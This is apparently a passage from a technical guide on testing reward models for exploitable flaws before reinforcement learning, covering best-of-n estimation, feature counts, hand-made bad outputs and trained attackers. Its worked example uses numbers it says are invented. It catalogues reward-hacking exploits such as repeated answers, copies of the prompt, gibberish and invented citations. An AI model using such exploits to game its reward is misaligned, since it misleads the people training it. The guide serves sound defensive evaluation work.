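estimate for best-of-n = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · v_i, summed over i from n to N

Suppose N = 4 and n = 2. Of the six possible pairs, the lowest-scoring output has the higher reward in none, the next in one, the third in two and the top one in three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If a referee rates the four outputs 3, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10, from lowest to highest reward, best-of-2 has an estimated rating of (5 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5.5. The same ratings give 5.0 for a single draw, 5.0 for best-of-3 and 4.0 for best-of-4, so estimated quality rises and then falls as n increases.

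The estimator is unbiased, or right on average, for every n up to N. In a large pool the binomial coefficients become unwieldy, since C(1024, 512) has more than 300 digits. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by canceling the common factors. Equivalently, one can give the top output a weight of n/N and multiply the weight by (i − n)/(i − 1) at each step down from output i to output i − 1.

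The value v_i can be a rating, the length of the output, or 1 if the output contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. A program can compute values like the last two for the whole pool and plot them against n. People can't rate half a million outputs, so for human ratings the developer draws one output per prompt, using the weights as probabilities. At n = N, this is the top output. Rating outputs drawn at a small n is also useful, since some exploits disappear at a large n.

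Error bars should reflect the number of prompts. Outputs to the same prompt resemble each other, so 512,000 outputs to 500 prompts provide far less information than 512,000 independent observations would. A simple method is to draw 500 prompts at random with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

Sometimes a developer already has ratings, such as user feedback, but for only one ordinary output per prompt. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to reuse them in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. They weight each rating by how much more often best-of-n would return that output than a single draw would. For long outputs that rarely repeat, the weight is approximately n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of outputs that score no higher. F can be estimated from unrated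 outputs. They also train a model to predict ratings, which reduces the noise, and their confidence bounds hold for all the compared values of n at once, which is necessary when looking for the curve's peak. But the weights are so uneven that, at n = 64 and without the prediction model, 500 such ratings carry about as much information as 16 ratings of actual winners. Old ratings are therefore useful when n is small, but it's better to rate the winners when n is large.

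### Rating winners against random picks

A rater should compare each winner with a random output from the same pool for the same prompt, with the two unlabeled and in random order. An invented fact in a winner may only mean that the model that wrote it often invents facts, and the comparison shows whether selection made the problem worse. The comparison also controls for hard prompts and strict raters. Raters should note in a few words what is wrong with the worse output, because these notes supply the first list of features to count.

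A second reward model can replace some of the human ratings. *WebGPT* used one trained on a separate part of the data, and its scores were good predictors of human preferences up to n = 64. The researchers expected its scores to be too high at much larger n, because the search would eventually exploit the second model too.

If there are more winners than anyone can read, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) offers a possible way to choose among them. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs. The prediction tends to be poor on unusual outputs, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an output is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing a winner. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n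 = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

In one example, a wrong solution to a word problem about laundry scored the highest of 1,000 solutions. It was long, looked careful and ignored the required answer format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th.

When testing a reward model, a developer should not use the penalty to select winners, because it would hide the exploits. The developer could instead select them by the plain reward and read those with the largest prediction errors first. Yu and colleagues did not try this. It would probably catch garbled or oddly formatted text but miss errors like COMET's wrong years, because a sentence with one wrong digit looks familiar. The developer should therefore also read a random sample of the winners.

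### Counting features, repairing and rescoring

A single bad winner may be an accident, so the next step is to count how often each suspicious feature occurs among the winners and in the whole pool. Length, lists, jargon and vagueness are good ones to start with. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and judges preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of its comparisons, and that their preferences on vagueness and jargon differed from people's more than half the time. Lamparth and colleagues would add expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

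Other features are harder to guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases and refine them against the scores. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors redundant spacing and hallucinated content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from just 50 pairs of answers per reward model. It keeps a proposed bias only if people disagree with the reward model about the pair and the score changes as predicted both when the feature is added and when it is removed. A developer can make these edits by hand, removing an invented citation from a winner and adding one to a random pick, and then score both again.

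These comparisons have to be made within prompts, because search and training both compare answers to the same prompt. Correlations pooled across prompts can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models. Across all prompts together, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

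After each repair, the developer rescores the stored pool and recounts every feature, including those the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues show why with a GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A length penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both at their original levels. They attribute this to the optimization moving from one feature to another that the reward model also overrates. Keeping about a fifth of the prompts out of all repair work also helps, because the final check then uses prompts that the repairs were not fitted to.

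### What plain sampling misses

Several additional checks reach outputs that the starting model rarely or never produces. The costs below assume outputs of 400 tokens.

| Check | Cost | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made bad outputs | A few thousand scores, which take minutes | Anything that someone thinks of |
| Samples from a later checkpoint | One more pool | Exploits that earlier reinforcement learning has made more common |
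| Four rounds of best-of-8 fine-tuning | About 13 million sampled tokens and some light training | Exploits up to 4,096 times too rare to see directly |
| Pilot run of 100 steps | A tenth of a 1,000-step run | Exploits that build up gradually, and failures caused by the algorithm |
| A trained attacker | A full training run | Bad outputs that ordinary training might never reach |

The developer should start with hand-made outputs because they take almost no effort to produce. For each prompt, the developer scores an empty answer, a greeting, a copy of the prompt, a good answer written twice, a good answer to a different prompt, and an answer in the wrong language. The developer should look into any that score higher than a typical sample. Reward models and judges in real training runs have wrongly given high scores to nearly all of these.

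Later checkpoints can come from an earlier run on a similar reward. If none are available, a few rounds of RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n winners, can be used instead. With 1,024 prompts per round and eight samples per prompt, each round can make an exploit at most eight times as common. Comparing counts between rounds shows which exploits are becoming more common.

The pilot run should use the same algorithm and settings as the real run. Problems that would appear late in training may appear sooner in a second pilot without the KL penalty. A pilot with a small model takes less compute and may show how far quality will fall, but a small model can learn different exploits than a large one does, as happened in the runs of Liu and colleagues.

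### Training an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a model to find bad outputs that a reward model scores highly. The attacker starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns by reinforcement learning. If an output scores above the starting model's average for that prompt, the attacker earns:

attacker's reward = R₁ − λ·R₂

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. Outputs below the average earn less than any output above it. The attacker therefore looks for text that the model under attack rates as good and the second model rates as terrible.

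Human annotators compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the target gave a higher score to the output that the annotators thought worse. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model on the target in the ordinary way for three times as long as was useful.

| Target | Attacker's success | Success of ordinary overtraining | Example of an exploit |
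|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

Because of the gap between the two success rates, the attacker's results are a poor predictor of what happens in ordinary training. A successful attack proves that the reward model has a flaw, but ordinary training with the same reward models mostly led to good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The flaws still seem to matter when training runs longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers added about 1,000 attacks to a reward model's training data, and models trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

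The attacker misses any flaw that both reward models share. Its exploits transferred weakly or not at all to other reward models, so a developer can't rely on a published list of exploits. Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, as long as an ordinary training run in the same study.

Another attack takes less compute because it only requires training a model that writes bad answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, train this model on reversed preferences and use it to build an answer one token at a time. At each position, they take the model's most probable next tokens and keep the one with the best combination of reward and probability. This method was much better than simpler ones at finding good answers with low scores. Random edits and prompted rewrites also found bad answers with high scores, the kind that training exploits,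 which is another reason to begin with hand-made outputs.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented, except the cost of training. A developer has an 8-billion-parameter chat model and three candidate reward models of the same size, A, B and C. The pool has 1,024 samples for each of 500 training prompts, or 512,000 samples in total. At 400 tokens per sample, that is about 205 million tokens.

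Suppose an A100 can generate 2,500 tokens a second or score 10,000. Generating the pool would take 23 GPU hours and scoring it would take 6 hours per reward model, or about 40 hours in total for three reward models. Bukharin and colleagues used 192 A100 hours for an ordinary training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, so training on all three reward models would take 576 hours, more than 14 times as much. The difference would be smaller with older software. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 A100 hours to generate and score 12.5 million answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, adjusted for model size, this pool would take about 160 hours, which is still less than one training run.

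Raters compare 300 winners with random picks. Each of the three reward models has 100 winners, and the 100 prompts and the random picks are the same for all three. Programs count features in the winners for all 500 prompts. All winners are at n = 1,024, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Whole pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner rated better than the random pick | – | 71% ± 9 | 58% ± 10 | 39% ± 10 |
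| Contains a list | 20% | 27% ± 4 | 24% ± 4 | 61% ± 4 |
| Contains an invented citation | 2% | 3% ± 1.5 | 11% ± 3 | 4% ± 2 |
| Average length in tokens | 400 | 420 | 430 | 690 |

The developer rejects C. Its winners are worse than random picks, since even the top of the interval is below 50%, and the counts suggest that it overrates long answers with lists. The estimated share of lists is already 44% at n = 16, so the problem isn't limited to extreme outputs.

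To choose between A and B, the developer can compare them on the prompts where their results differ, since both were rated on the same prompts. On 25 prompts only A's winner beat the random pick, and on 12 only B's did. The difference is 13 points, with a margin of 12, which barely excludes zero. Also, in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, search results did not predict which of several sound reward models would train the best model. The invented citations are a better reason to set B aside. B also scores outputs with such citations an average of 0.6 points above other outputs to the same prompt, so a model trained with B could learn to produce them.

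Reward model A then fails a hand-made check. On 180 of the 500 prompts, or 36% ± 4, it scores an answer written twice above the same answer written once. None of the 512,000 samples repeats itself in this way, so the search could not have revealed the problem. The developer adds a rule that gives the lowest score to any output that repeats a long passage, and applies it to the stored pool. The rule changes the winner on only two prompts and does not change any other count.

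The slight preference for lists remains, but the developer doesn't penalize it because a penalty might push the model towards something worse. Before running a 100-step pilot on A, the developer decides what result would justify full training. Raters must prefer the pilot model's answers to the starting model's, with the whole interval above 50%, and fewer than 40% of the pilot model's answers can contain lists. The pilot takes about 19 GPU hours. Raters prefer its answers in 64% ± 9 of 100 comparisons, 31% of the answers contain lists, and none repeats a long passage. The developer starts the full run on A and repeats the counts every 100 steps, including a count of paraphrased repetition, which the rule would miss.

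The search saves a smaller share of the money than of the GPU hours, because the outputs must be rated either way. If a comparison takes five minutes, the 300 ratings take 25 hours. At $40 an hour for raters and $2 an hour for a GPU, the ratings cost $1,000 and the search $80, for a total of $1,080. Three training runs would cost about $1,150, plus $1,000 for ratings, or about twice as much in total. For models with 70 billion parameters, computing would cost nearly nine times as much and the ratings would cost the same. Including ratings, the total would then be about $1,700 for the search and $11,100 for the three training runs.

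### How the test can mislead

A referee that shares the reward model's bias will approve its exploits, as related translation metrics did. Language-model judges can fail in the same way. Of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, human annotators confirmed 83%, DeepSeek-R1 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Some of that gap may come from inconsistent verdicts, because Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack only if the judge gave the same verdict with the responses in both orders. Even so, a developer who relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the attacks.

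With MBR decoding, a bad winner may be due to the sampled references, so the developer should score suspicious winners again with human references.

One-off noise can look like an exploit if the developer reads only a few winners. The developer can check by rewording a bad winner without fixing its flaw, then scoring it again. If its lead disappears, the score probably depended on the exact wording. If ten rewordings all keep the lead, the error is probably general.

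Finding no exploit among S independent samples only limits the exploit rate to about 3/S. Training can multiply rates far below that, so a clean result does not prove that the reward is safe. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write code that draws pictures, then estimated how many samples an early checkpoint would need for its best drawing to match those of later checkpoints. The estimate, made by extrapolation, was between a million and 100 million per prompt, although training had lasted only about 1,000 steps. Earlier work on mathematics had estimated 100 to 1,000. These estimates are for good outputs, not exploits, but training may go as far beyond sampling in finding a flaw in the reward.
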